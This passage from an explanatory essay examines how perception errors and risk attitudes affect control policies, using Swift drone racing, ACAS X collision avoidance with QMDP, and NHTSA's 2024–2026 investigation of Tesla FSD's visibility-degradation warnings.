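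A new policy can change the perception errors, so Kaufmann and colleagues flew the retrained policy with its onboard sensors, recorded the errors again and trained a third policy on them. In simulation, the second and third policies differed by only about 0.09 metres in distance from the gate centres and 0.02 seconds in lap time, so one round of correction was enough on this track. It might not be enough elsewhere, since the error model describes one drone and one track, and the researchers warn that Swift can fail if the lighting changes.

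Swift's reward also directly encourages the policy to gather information. It includes a term for keeping the next gate in view, because seeing the gate improves the position estimate. In the tests with simulated errors, keeping the gate in view brought no benefit, because the errors did not depend on where the camera pointed.

Swift maximises its expected reward, which includes a penalty for crashing, so it is not risk-averse. It flies the same way whether it is ahead or behind. Of its ten defeats, four followed a collision with a gate, four followed a collision with the opponent, and in the other two it was slower. A more cautious policy might have avoided some of the gate collisions, but with slower laps. Caution alone is unlikely to have prevented the collisions with the opponent, because Swift has no information about the other drone.

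### Trials that vary the sensor

The Swift trial shows that a good sensing model helps a policy whose attitude to risk is fixed, and the nano-drone trial shows that risk aversion helps when the sensors are fixed. Neither trial tests whether a good sensing model can make up for a lack of risk aversion, or the reverse.

A more recent trial, *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026), also focuses on how the policy learns about risk. It trains a drone using a risk map and tests it in simulated corridors, where obstacles move at 1 to 5 metres per second, and in real clutter. Without the risk map in training, the drone flew aggressively and came close to colliding. This comparison changes the training signal but not the sensor.

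The nano-drone could be used to test risk aversion and sensing together. An experimenter could fly it at several values of α with all four lasers, then cover one laser and repeat the flights without retraining. If risk aversion compensates for the missing laser, it should prevent more crashes with three lasers than with four. Another useful test would replace the motion-capture position with an onboard estimate.

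### ACAS X, a policy computed in advance

ACAS X is a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The version for airliners tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is related to RL but is not an example of it, because its policy was not learned by trial and error. Its designers wrote down the transition probabilities and the penalties, including a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for each alert, and a computer calculated the policy by working backwards in time.

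The result is a table giving the expected future cost of every combination of state and advice. The state includes the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft and the time left until they meet. In flight, the system can only estimate this state, because range and bearing measurements contain noise and some transponders report altitude only in steps of 100 feet. A tracker therefore turns the reports into a weighted set of possible states, called an approximate belief. The system looks up the costs for each possible state, averages them using the weights and chooses the advice with the lowest average.

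This method, called QMDP, accounts for present uncertainty but assumes it will disappear at the next step. Suppose the other aircraft is equally likely to be slightly above or slightly below. Climbing has a penalty of 100 if the other aircraft is above and 0 if it is below, and descending has the opposite penalties, so both average 50. The table might give waiting for one second a penalty of 10 in either case, because it assumes the exact state will be known by then. Waiting therefore looks best, and it continues to look best after each equally vague report, until so little time is left that its penalty exceeds 50. A full POMDP policy would allow for the possibility that the reports stay vague.

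QMDP requires much less computation, and it works well when new reports soon resolve the uncertainty. It works less well with persistent errors. An aircraft in level flight at 10,040 feet, with a transponder that reports altitude in 100-foot increments, will report 10,000 feet every time, so the tracker has to treat the rounding as a bias rather than as independent noise.

Engineers judge aircraft collision avoidance systems by their risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it, usually estimated over a large set of simulated encounters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 encounters would end in a near collision without the system. If the system prevents 95 of these but causes 5 new ones by sending an aircraft the wrong way, 10 occur and the risk ratio is 0.1. The ratio does not show how many near collisions the system causes, and this number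 can grow when surveillance is poor.

To compare surveillance sources, an engineer can replay the same encounters with the same table and change only the simulated reports, much as Corso and colleagues did with their aircraft detectors. Any difference in the risk ratio must then come from the surveillance. But the ratio describes simulated encounters rather than accidents in service, and its accuracy depends on the error model for each source. For example, position broadcasts usually rely on satellite navigation, so interference can affect all aircraft in an area at once. An error model that samples each aircraft's errors independently would not include this effect.

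### Tesla's driver assistance in fog, glare and dust

The most detailed public record of a suspected sensing failure in cars concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. Documents from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describe FSD's cameras and software but not how Tesla trained the driving policy, so they give no basis for treating FSD as an RL system.

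According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. It also introduced a degradation detection system, meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. The driver is the backup controller, so the warning must come early enough for them to take over.

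NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian in one crash, and the other three involved Model 3s. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the second stage of a defect investigation. By then it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the new stage covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 in the first.

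The alleged defect is that the degradation detection system fails to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

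*US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (The Star, 2026) reports, citing NHTSA, that Tesla says FSD is designed to detect visibility problems and alert the driver. Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash that happened in November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It did not claim that the update would have prevented those three, and it did not identify a possible effect on the other six.

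On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Many of them amount to asking for the sensing model. It asks how far the sensors can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, and how often it is right or wrong. NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

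Other requests concern false alarms, which can far outnumber correct warnings when the hazard is rare. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the detector gives a warning in 90% of those minutes and in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes, it gives 90 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so 92% of warnings are false and drivers may learn to ignore them. Raising the warning threshold reduces false warnings but misses more real hazards. NHTSA asks Tesla to describe any such trade-off in its efforts to reduce false braking. It also asks why a 2024 update changed one visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

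A late warning is more dangerous if the driver isn't watching the road. In 2025, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Tesla questioning public statements that upcoming updates would require less attention from drivers.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on the individual crashes and on the effects of reducing false alarms (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The engineering analysis was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

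### What nine crashes can establish

The distance driven in poor visibility is unknown, so the nine crashes can't be turned into a crash rate. According to the documents, the count may also be too low, because limitations in Tesla's data and labels prevented a uniform search for such crashes. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by model and driving mode, but this would not show how many of those miles were in fog or glare. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether FSD crashes more often in these conditions than human drivers do, or than an earlier version of FSD did.

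The nine cases also come from a search for crashes, so they exclude times when the detector failed and nothing happened, and times when it gave a warning and the driver took over. They can show how the system fails but not how often its warnings work.

Individual reports can leave out details needed to analyze sensing. After a fatal crash in New Jersey on 22 August 2026, Tesla confirmed that driver assistance had been active within the last 30 seconds before the crash. According to UA.News' *Tesla confirms assistance system before fatal New Jersey crash*, Tesla withheld the software version and the description of the crash as confidential business information. The crash report does not establish whether the system or the driver was steering when the car left the road.

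A crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 poses the same difficulty. A Tesla drove through a motorway closure marked with cones, flares and emergency lights and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he was asleep and FSD was on. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that the lights had impaired the cameras. The cameras may have recorded the scene correctly and the policy responded badly, or the system may have failed to notice that the driver was asleep.

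Comparing cars with and without radar would not isolate the effect of the sensor either. Tesla introduced the degradation detector when it began to remove the radar, and it has changed the software since. Older and newer cars therefore differ in much more than their sensors, and their owners may drive on different roads and in different weather.

Replaying the recorded camera data would be more informative, because engineers could run different versions of the software on the same images and see which one warns or brakes first. They could test a more risk-averse policy in the same way, although the replay becomes less reliable once that policy would have moved the car off its recorded path. The benefit of such a policy would depend on what the perception system had reported. If the system had given a 5% probability to a vehicle ahead, a risk-averse policy might have braked where a risk-neutral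 one did not. If the vehicle never appeared in the estimate, risk aversion could have helped only if the policy treated the glare itself as a danger.
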